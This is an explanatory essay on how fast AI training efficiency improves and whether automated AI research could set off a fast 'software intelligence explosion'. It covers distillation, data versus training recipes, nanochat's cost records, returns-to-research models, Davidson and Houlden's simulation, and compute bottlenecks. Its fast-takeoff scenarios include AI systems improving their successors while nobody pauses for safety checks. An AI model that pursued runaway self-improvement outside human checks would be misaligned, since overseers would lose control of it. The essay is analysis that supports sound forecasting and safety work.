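The reader who collected the utilization figures gave more credit to methods, and compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as evidence of algorithmic gains, since none of the models used distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind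 may also have had better unpublished methods. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, because both the data and the methods differed.

If Millidge is right, automated research might speed up AI less than one would expect from a high rate of "algorithmic" progress. Paying experts to cover one skill after another is slow and expensive, and he doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. He became slightly more inclined to expect a long wait for human-level AI because developers still needed so much of this work. He also saw signs that new methods were contributing more by 2025 than from 2022 to 2024.

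### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Synthetic data is text that AI systems write for training other systems. It overlaps with *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows only which word came next, but a teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every other word, so the student learns more from each example.

DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT, an apparent 33-fold saving. But this method required training BERT first, and training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

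The compute per model falls if the teacher has many students. Training ten students at 3 units each, plus the teacher at 100, takes 130 units, or 13 per student, a 7.7-fold reduction. A company that has already trained the teacher for another purpose may reasonably count only the extra 3 units per student. But the compute needed to create a capability for the first time includes the teacher's, which the usual figures leave out.

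Distillation also helps explain why models get cheaper to use. Another study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of running a model of fixed quality improved about 3-fold a year, which Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation. A reader objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain, after which small models improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes answered that students improve when their teachers do. For example, if a student needed 100 billion parameters to reach some score with last year's teacher, it might need only 40 billion with this year's. The cost of running a model that reaches that score then keeps falling, but only as long as someone keeps training better teachers, which has so far taken more and more compute.

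A model can also learn from answers that it, or another model of the same size, reached after thinking for a long time. This doesn't require a larger teacher, so it could improve the most capable models without more chips. Generating the answers still takes compute, which the usual figures for training compute may also omit.

### A test of data against model design

To settle the question, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute, a version of the two-by-two test for speech recognition. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment close to this. The researchers took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models from scratch using the combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText,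 a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for 66% of the sum of the two gains. The researchers concluded that the gains were mostly independent, because the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores.

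The savings in compute overlap more than this suggests. If they were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the researchers also report that the newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by 1.57-fold a year, which is only 15-fold over six years. If both separate savings were measured against the 2019 pair, data would account for most of the combined gain, but its share would range from 52% if we count it last to 92% if we count it first.

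The result may not hold for large models. The biggest training runs use about ten million times as much compute as these did. Filtering helps small models most, as in the study that Forethought cites, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. In a large run, strict filtering may leave so little text that developers have to repeat it many times, which works less well than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. The researchers also gave every model the same tokeniser and a fairly short context, so they could not measure improvements in either. Many changes to model design are mainly meant to stop very large runs from failing, so their benefit doesn't show up in small runs.

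The results also depended on the choice of benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset of scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and other text, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks tested general knowledge in ordinary English, so training on patents or code helped little. The Pile might have come out ahead on a coding benchmark.

Most of the newer datasets were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so much. The experiment did not include synthetic data or data written by experts, either of which could extend the supply. But according to the article, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says much of this progress came from work that AI systems could automate, namely selecting different text, training a model on it and checking whether the scores rise. Automated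 research might therefore speed up filtering a great deal, even if the improvements later ran out.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later wrote nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. In January 2026 he used it to train a model that slightly outscored GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The run took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73 (Karpathy 2026, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*).

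$43,000 / $73 ≈ 600

Over seven years, that is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Karpathy gives in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Karpathy credited hardware, faster kernels, better algorithms and better data, but did not say how much each contributed. Byrnes suggested a split:

| Source | Factor | Growth per year | Share in log terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 6× | 1.29× | 28% |
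| Core learning methods | 5× | 1.26× | 25% |
| Optimisations | 2.5× | 1.14× | 14% |
| Data | 8× | 1.35× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 2.49× | 100% |

The split is largely conjecture. Byrnes offered it to show that his five categories *could* account for the fall in cost, and said he had not checked it in detail. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year, and even that is an average over many chips rather than a comparison of these two. Many combinations of the other three factors would multiply to the required 100. For example, if optimisations contributed 5× and data 4×, the total would be the same, but data's share would fall from 33% to 22%.

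Some evidence supports a large contribution from data. GPT-2 learned from pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages that may be better preparation for CORE's tests of knowledge and reasoning. The experiment on recipes and datasets used a similar amount of compute and found separate gains of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from recipes, not far from Byrnes's 8× and 5×. But its combined gain of 15× is well below the 40× that Byrnes's two factors imply.

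Removing the hardware factor leaves a 100-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. Core learning methods alone would account for 1.26-fold a year. The annual rate calculated from the same fall in cost can therefore be 2.5-fold, 1.9-fold or 1.26-fold, depending on what we count as algorithmic progress.

### Speed records in 2026

Later nanochat runs give better evidence about individual changes because Karpathy kept the hardware fixed at eight H100s. The times come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and the shares are calculated from them.

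| Date | Main change | Hours to match GPT-2 | Share of the gain in log terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | 8-bit precision | 2.91 | 8% |
| 5 February | Larger batches of text per step | 2.76 | 10% |
| 4 March | New dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix | 2.02 | 60% |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI system | 1.80 | 22% |

One change of dataset saved more training time than all the other changes combined. Karpathy found it only after trying several other datasets, none of which helped. The low-precision run shows that making each operation much faster can shorten training only slightly. Each step took less time, but the model learned slightly less from it, and total training time fell by only about 4%.

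For the last row, an AI system searched for improvements on its own using a 12-layer model, and its changes also worked on the 24-layer model. This is a small, direct example of automated research that speeds up training on fixed hardware. However, people chose the goal and built the test, and the system needed only short experiments to see whether a change helped.

These shares are rough because model size and training length also changed between some runs, and chance affects the scores. When Karpathy ran the ClimbMix version seven times, three runs fell short of GPT-2's score, though the average was just above it. A 1.7-fold gain in less than six weeks also doesn't give a useful yearly rate, because a new project has many easy improvements to make. At nanochat's rental price of about $24 an hour, a 1.80-hour run costs $43, a thousandth of the original cost of GPT-2. The January run achieved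 about half of the chips' rated speed at 16-bit precision, so perfect utilization could at most have halved its time.

### Amodei's "compute multipliers"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a faster rate than any of these. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he guessed that the gain from algorithms had risen to about 4-fold a year. A 2020 paper from his team had estimated about 1.68-fold a year, the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. He wrote that AI companies regularly discover "compute multipliers". With a 2× multiplier, a company can get for $5 million the performance that used to cost $10 million. Most multipliers are around 1.2×, some are around 2×, and a few are around 10×.

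Byrnes found this hard to believe. Progress of 4-fold a year for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold, far more than he could account for with known methods. He suspected that Amodei was counting some engineering gains twice, as in the utilization example. A reader replied that Amodei had described only the current rate, not the average over seven years. Byrnes doubted that progress could have been so much slower in earlier years, when more easy improvements remained to be found.

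Amodei probably meant the fall in the cost of training a model of a given quality, from all sources except higher spending. He wrote that new hardware has the same effect as a better method, and that the 1.68 figure had left out hardware and efficiency. Later in the essay he called the 4-fold rate a trend in the "cost curve" and used it to judge whether DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap. He discussed training for reasoning separately, so the figure apparently excludes it.

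On this reading, if hardware price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, methods and engineering account for the remaining factor of about 3.1 in Amodei's 4-fold figure. That is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for algorithms. Karpathy's 2.5-fold figure also includes hardware, so it is more comparable to Amodei's, though it covers a longer period and a much smaller model.

The reading also determines how forecasters should use the number. In the worked example of effective compute, spending grows 3.1-fold a year and training compute 4-fold. Multiplying Amodei's 4 by growth in spending gives about 12-fold growth in effective compute, matching the example. Multiplying it by growth in training compute gives 16-fold, which counts hardware improvement twice.

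## The case for fast takeoff from software progress alone

Growth rates like Amodei's apply when people do the research and developers keep buying chips. The case for a fast takeoff instead assumes that AI systems do the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Its central idea, that machines could design better machines, is much older than language models.

### Good and Yudkowsky

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Shulman and Armstrong (2011) list him among several researchers who expected AI systems to greatly speed up technological progress by designing their successors.

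The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why the process would repeat. He argues that a machine more intelligent than people can design a better machine than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself.

This argument gives the order of events but not their timing. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If each later design takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, only three successors will appear in the first ten years. Thorstad (2024) raises this kind of objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported.

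Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to supply the missing rates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what returns a system would get from using its intelligence to improve itself. He noted that evolution did not take longer and longer to produce each advance from early hominids to modern humans, which suggested that the returns do not diminish steeply. He also used evidence from chess programs and economic growth. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he concluded that an explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds". His evidence could do little to narrow that range, since none of it came from a system that was improving itself.

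### Shulman and Sandberg's hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a common hardware-based forecast that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and the software would follow within another two decades. Critics such as Lanier replied that people could have fast hardware and still not know how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

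Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs both suitable software and enough computing power to run it.
2. Suppose software is the harder part, because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't replace a thousand working for ten.
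3. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime and passes the level that a human-level system needs.
4. When someone finds the last missing piece of software, existing machines can immediately run many copies of the system, or run it much faster than a person thinks.
5. The copies can then do AI research, so research effort jumps without any wait for new chips.

Sandberg calls the spare computing power in the fourth step a "hardware overhang". Suppose a project's budget in 2030 buys enough computing power to run one human-level artificial researcher, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project must wait two years to run a second researcher. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the same budget can run 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them on the first day. Salamon (2011) makes a similar point about speed, noting that software can move to faster hardware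 but a brain can't.

Someone pessimistic about software should therefore expect a later but sharper takeoff, while an optimist should expect an earlier one that starts no faster than hardware improves. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect a takeoff that was both late and smooth. If Allen and Greaves were right that software was the obstacle, they had reason to expect a sudden change once somebody overcame it.

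The argument's weak point is the idea of a "last missing piece", which treats software as either absent or complete. Developers can often make up for poor software with more hardware. The builders of Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov with specialised chips instead of waiting for better software, and so used up the overhang. If AI develops in the same way, the first human-level system will be an inefficient program that needs almost all the hardware its developer can afford.

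### From one system to hundreds of thousands

Even an inefficient first system might leave a lot of hardware free, because training a modern model takes far more computation than running one copy. Eth and Davidson estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

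Rough arithmetic supports the estimate. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. Chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could therefore generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or nearly 6 million tokens a second. Ten words are about 13 tokens, so the chips could run roughly 450,000 copies of the model, each writing ten words a second. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

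However, a copy may do less work than a human researcher. The first systems to match experts might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, Eth and Davidson note, even 10 million copies would do only the work of a few thousand people. They expect the thinking time to fall soon afterwards, and guess that automated research would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

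### Why progress speeds up or fades

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate these opposing effects with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so that the chips can run two systems. Each later doubling needs more papers than the one before, three times as many in the first case below and one and a half times as many in the second.

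| Doubling | AI systems at work | Case 1: papers needed | Case 1: months | Case 2: papers needed | Case 2: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. A *software intelligence explosion* is this kind of accelerating progress on fixed hardware.

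The *returns to research*, *r*, put the balance into one number. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *S* is efficiency and *R* is all the research done so far,

*S* ∝ *R*^*r*

The threshold follows in four steps:

1. For *S* to double, *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
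3. On fixed chips, each doubling of *S* also doubles the number of AI researchers, so they do a given amount of work in half the time.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 1, this factor is 1 and software grows exponentially at a steady rate. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. *r* approaches ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 in the toy model's first case and ln 2 / ln 1.5 = 1.71 in its second.

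Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 days |

If *r* stayed at 3, all the remaining doublings would happen in the next eight days, and efficiency would become infinite on day 82. That can't happen, so *r* must fall towards zero as software approaches the maximum efficiency the hardware allows. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit would be just above human level.

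The first row also matters for policy. With *r* at 0.7, progress fades, but software still improves 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think that is perhaps similar to a recent year's combined gains from software, hardware and spending, and the gains would come from systems that could already do AI research.

### Where attribution enters

Nobody can observe *r* for automated research yet, so forecasters infer it from human research. If effort has grown by the same factor every year for a long time, cumulative effort grows by that factor too. The relation between *S* and *R* then gives

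*r* = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

The numerator is the rate of algorithmic progress, which depends on how we divide past gains between software and everything else. Suppose research effort grows 3-fold a year:

| Growth in efficiency per year | *r* | A 30-day doubling is followed by one of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 98 days | Fades quickly |
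| 3× | 1.0 | 30 days | Steady exponential growth |
| 10× | 2.1 | 21 days | Accelerates |

Published estimates of software progress cover this whole range. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1.5-fold a year at small scale, while Anson Ho guesses 10-fold a year for all training. Attributing a past gain to hardware instead of software can therefore change the forecast from explosive progress to progress that fades, even though total past progress stays the same.

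Research effort is as hard to measure as efficiency. With efficiency tripling each year, *r* is 1.6 if effort doubles each year and 0.68 if effort grows 5-fold. Most studies count researchers, but a field that expands quickly may hire less experienced people, so effort may grow more slowly than headcount.

Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's estimates of *r*, made by comparing efficiency with the number of researchers. The central values are 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for Boolean satisfiability. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, where the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4.

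They also calculate an *r* of around 4 for algorithms in general, using the 28% yearly improvement that Sherry and Thompson found for the median family of algorithms and growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. But the 28% applies to problems with a billion items. The lower medians for a million and a thousand items would give values of about 2.1 and 0.9, so problem size alone can move *r* across the threshold.

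These studies measure only efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between roughly 1 and 4 to allow for post-training and new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer grow. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely" but say nobody can be confident either way.

The lower range reflects the most damaging objection, which is that researchers achieved the historical returns while their computing power was growing fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not slow progress until the late stages.

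Training time is another obstacle, since each new generation of AI may take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a 10-fold gain for improving the model.

The toy model also assumes that twice as many AI systems produce twice as much useful research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, while two research teams may make the same discovery. Human researchers also duplicate one another's work, so estimates of *r* already include part of this loss, but a sudden jump from thousands of researchers to millions could make the loss much larger.

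### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In August 2025 Tom Davidson and Houlden published a simulation of how fast and how far such an explosion would go. It begins when AI takes over all research at a company, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in intellectual labour. It assumes that compute stays constant and that nobody pauses to check for safety or legal risks.

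The simulation also allows for duplicated work and the need for experiments. If doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by only 2^*p*, each doubling of software takes

2^[*p*(1/*r* − 1)]

times as long as the one before. The threshold is still *r* = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gently. With *r* at 3 and *p* at 0.3, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, instead of 0.63 times.

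Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median estimate is that 900 times as much labour would speed up progress by a factor of only 8. A simple economic model gave a factor of 15, and surveys of a few AI researchers implied 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

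They reached the median for *r* through a chain of adjustments:

| Step | *r* |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger scales (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish before automation arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

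The result depends heavily on two adjustments. Without the doubling for capability in the second step, it falls to about 0.6. The other adjustment, the factor of 9/16, is the ratio of Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time to Hernandez and Brown's. It assumes that progress is slower at a fixed level of accuracy, which Erdil and Besiroglu's own fixed-accuracy results do not support. Removing this factor raises the result to about 2.1.

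At the medians, *r* starts just above 1 and falls steadily as software approaches its limits. It drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, so software progress accelerates slightly at first and then slows down. A typical run looks more like a large, sudden speedup that gradually fades than like an explosion.

The main results are probabilities that software alone would bring several years' worth of overall AI progress in a short time. The simulation assumes that software and compute each account for half of recent progress, so three years' worth of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

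This can be used to estimate how much of the result comes from the feedback loop. Suppose software progressed at a constant multiple of its recent pace. Fitting three years of AI progress into one year would then take a multiple of at least 6. The simulation treats each doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the chance of a multiple of at least 6 is ln(32/6) / ln(32/2), or 60%. The last column gives the same calculation for each result.

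| AI progress | Time taken | Simulation | Constant speed-up only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out, so the initial speed-up alone gives almost the same odds. The feedback loop matters for the chance of a very short burst. Someone who doubts that *r* exceeds 1 could therefore still accept the first two results, as long as *r* is not far below 1.

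The chance also depends directly on how much of AI progress is attributed to software. Ho's interval for that share runs from 33% to 74%. At 33%, three years of AI progress would need a ninefold speed-up, and the chance at a constant speed falls from 60% to 46%. At 74%, the chance rises to 75%.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They are least sure of the distance to the limits of software. To estimate it, they assumed that the first fully automated researchers would take about 10,000 times as much compute to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They then guessed how far learning could improve beyond the human level through better data, better algorithms and easier coordination.

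The simulation doesn't represent how AI systems would find improvements, and it assumes that capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have in recent years. Its forecast of progress is probably too low in one respect, because it holds compute constant. Starting from fully automated research may push the forecast too high, since partly automated research would already have used up some of the gains. A version that models the gradual approach to full automation raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 18% to 32%, but it also assumes a higher initial *r* and more room for improvement.

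### Byrnes's route through a new paradigm

Davidson and Houlden rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless a very different approach to AI replaces the present one. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects one to. He thinks language models will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks superintelligence will instead come from a learning algorithm more like the brain's, probably in 5 to 25 years.

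Byrnes points to the brain as proof that a powerful and fairly simple algorithm exists. The brain's design fits in the genome and changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet it has let people invent farming, computers and rockets. He expects that once a system based on such an algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most two years and perhaps 30 person-years of work. He guesses that training would need about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. If so, the data centres built for language models would be the kind of hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described.

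This route doesn't depend on *r* exceeding 1, or even on AI systems doing research. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much emphasis on self-improvement, because an AI system good enough to transform AI research would already have passed the decisive point.

The case for fast takeoff from software alone requires developers to perfect a new method quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two views of how long this takes. In the first, developers soon get close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware. In the second, every method has a long series of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together multiply efficiency by orders of magnitude. Suppose the first working version of a new method is 1,000 times less efficient than it could be. If efficiency triples each year, closing the gap takes more than six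 years, and people see many intermediate systems along the way. If developers close it in a few months, the world has almost no warning.

Byrnes favours the first school, partly because he thinks core learning methods for language models have improved little since the Transformer. Such slow progress weakens the case for a fast takeoff through automated research on those methods. If efficiency grew only 1.3-fold a year while effort grew 3-fold, *r* would be about 0.24, and the gains from automated research would soon fade. But to Byrnes, the slow growth suggests that developers found most of the gains early. He expects the same with the next paradigm, which would support the other route to a fast takeoff.

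He calls this weak evidence and says that image recognition might be different. It does seem to be, since the 44-fold gain over AlexNet came from convolutional networks like AlexNet. Byrnes thinks a brain-like paradigm would mature faster than language models did, because it would not depend on large collections of training data and its experiments would be cheap.

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed reply in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that a weaker version of any new paradigm would come first, and that developers would run it on huge clusters and combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, he argues, someone would have used far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He adds that the core of a language model fits in a 30-page guide, yet developers took many years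 to get from that core to current systems.

Byrnes had challenged defenders of a smooth takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let a new paradigm do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence. Greenblatt answers that the bottleneck is efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, and he expects the improvements that remove this disadvantage to take a while. He uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, which Byrnes had cited as a case of rapid progress past human level. Greenblatt estimates that it took 30 to 300 times as much compute to reach a strongly superhuman level as to reach a skilled human one. If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, that increase would take between two and a half and four years. Developers who already had large data centres could reach it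 much sooner.

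## Whether software progress would continue on fixed compute

A large data centre speeds up research only until researchers are using all of it. After that, an automated workforce could run short of computing power in two ways. It might lack *experiment compute*, the computation used to test research ideas, and so be unable to tell which of its ideas are good. Or it might lack training compute, because its best new methods help only in training runs larger than its chips can handle.

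Formal models of a software intelligence explosion often omit both limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, accounts for duplicated research and for tasks that only people can do, but not for a shortage of either kind of compute.

Real companies don't have a fixed stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But a software explosion that multiplied efficiency many times over in a few months would outpace data centre construction, so the stock of chips would be nearly fixed while the explosion lasted.

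### The limit on training

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit on training with an extreme case:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose *T* is 100. As *A* rises from 10 to 100, *C* rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If *A* then rises to 1,000, *C* stays at 10,000, because the training runs are too small to benefit from the better algorithms. Capability rises again only when the company gets more chips.

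Real methods are less extreme, since even the Transformer saved some compute in small models. Cunningham and colleagues also think researchers with a fixed number of chips might turn to methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do.

### How much compute goes to research

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI based the estimate on reports of OpenAI's total spending and on its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) then compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had disclosed their R&D spending when they went public.

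| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 90% at OpenAI covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. A share of spending also differs from a share of operations, because chips sit idle more often during research. If research got half as many operations per dollar as the final runs did, the final runs would account for about 18% of the operations.

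These figures show that companies find experiments worth paying for, but not that experiments are irreplaceable. A company might run many experiments simply because compute has become cheap compared with researchers' time. An R&D department could also free up little compute for experiments internally. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024 and spent the money on research, its research compute would have grown by only about 11%. For a larger increase, it would have had to take chips away from its customers.

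### Substitutes and complements

If AI systems multiply research labour while compute stays fixed, the effect on software progress depends on how well labour can replace compute. A larger workforce could design its experiments more carefully or learn the same things from smaller ones, in which case labour and compute are *substitutes*. But if every idea needs a compute-intensive test before anyone can rely on it, labour and compute are *complements*, and the extra researchers spend their time waiting for compute to run their tests.

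Economists describe both cases with one production function:

*F* = [*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour (human or artificial), and *γ* is the weight of compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

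The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and compute doesn't, if the two start out with equal weight.

| Labour | *σ* = 2 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.83 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.46× | 1.41× | 1.40× | 1.33× |
| 10× | 4.3× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 30× | 10× | 6× | 2.0× |
| 10,000× | 2,550× | 100× | 15× | 2.0× |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 32× | 2× |

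If compute and research effort are complements, there is a limit to how much additional research effort can speed up software progress, but that limit may be high. The column for 0.83 corresponds to an example from Forethought in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. The limit also depends on the weight of compute. Raising that weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the limit in the same column from 32 to less than 8.

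Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the following conditions under which an explosion could occur on fixed chips, where *r* is the returns to research:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − *γ*) × *r* > 1 |
| Below 1 | Impossible if ideas get harder to find |

If *σ* is exactly 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, *r* must exceed 3 for an explosion to occur. If compute and research labor are complements (*σ* below 1), Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

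These conditions concern the long run. With *σ* at 0.83, growth could never become explosive in the mathematical sense, but research effort could still rise 15-fold, which would be a dramatic change in practice.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The estimates of *r* that Eth and Davidson use come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data concern the chess program Stockfish, whose developers measured its strength more than 250 times between 2013 and 2024. They fitted the equation

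growth rate of efficiency = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

where *A* is efficiency, *I* is the research input, and *θ* is a constant. The returns to research are *r* = *λ* / *β*. For Stockfish, *λ* was 0.39 and *β* was 0.48, so *r* was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the input speeds up progress 1.31-fold, but each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 1.39 times slower. If the input doubled every time efficiency did, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last.

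For Stockfish, the usual shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other gives 55% / 23%, or 2.4. This is nearly three times the fitted value and on the other side of the threshold. Many estimates of *r* for AI rely on this shortcut because nobody has data detailed enough for a better method.

The input for Stockfish was also unusual. Erdil and colleagues counted the tests that the project ran each day to check proposed changes, not the people who proposed them. Their best estimate therefore describes the effect of running more experiments. We can't use it to work out how much faster Stockfish would have improved with a thousand more programmers and the same number of tests.

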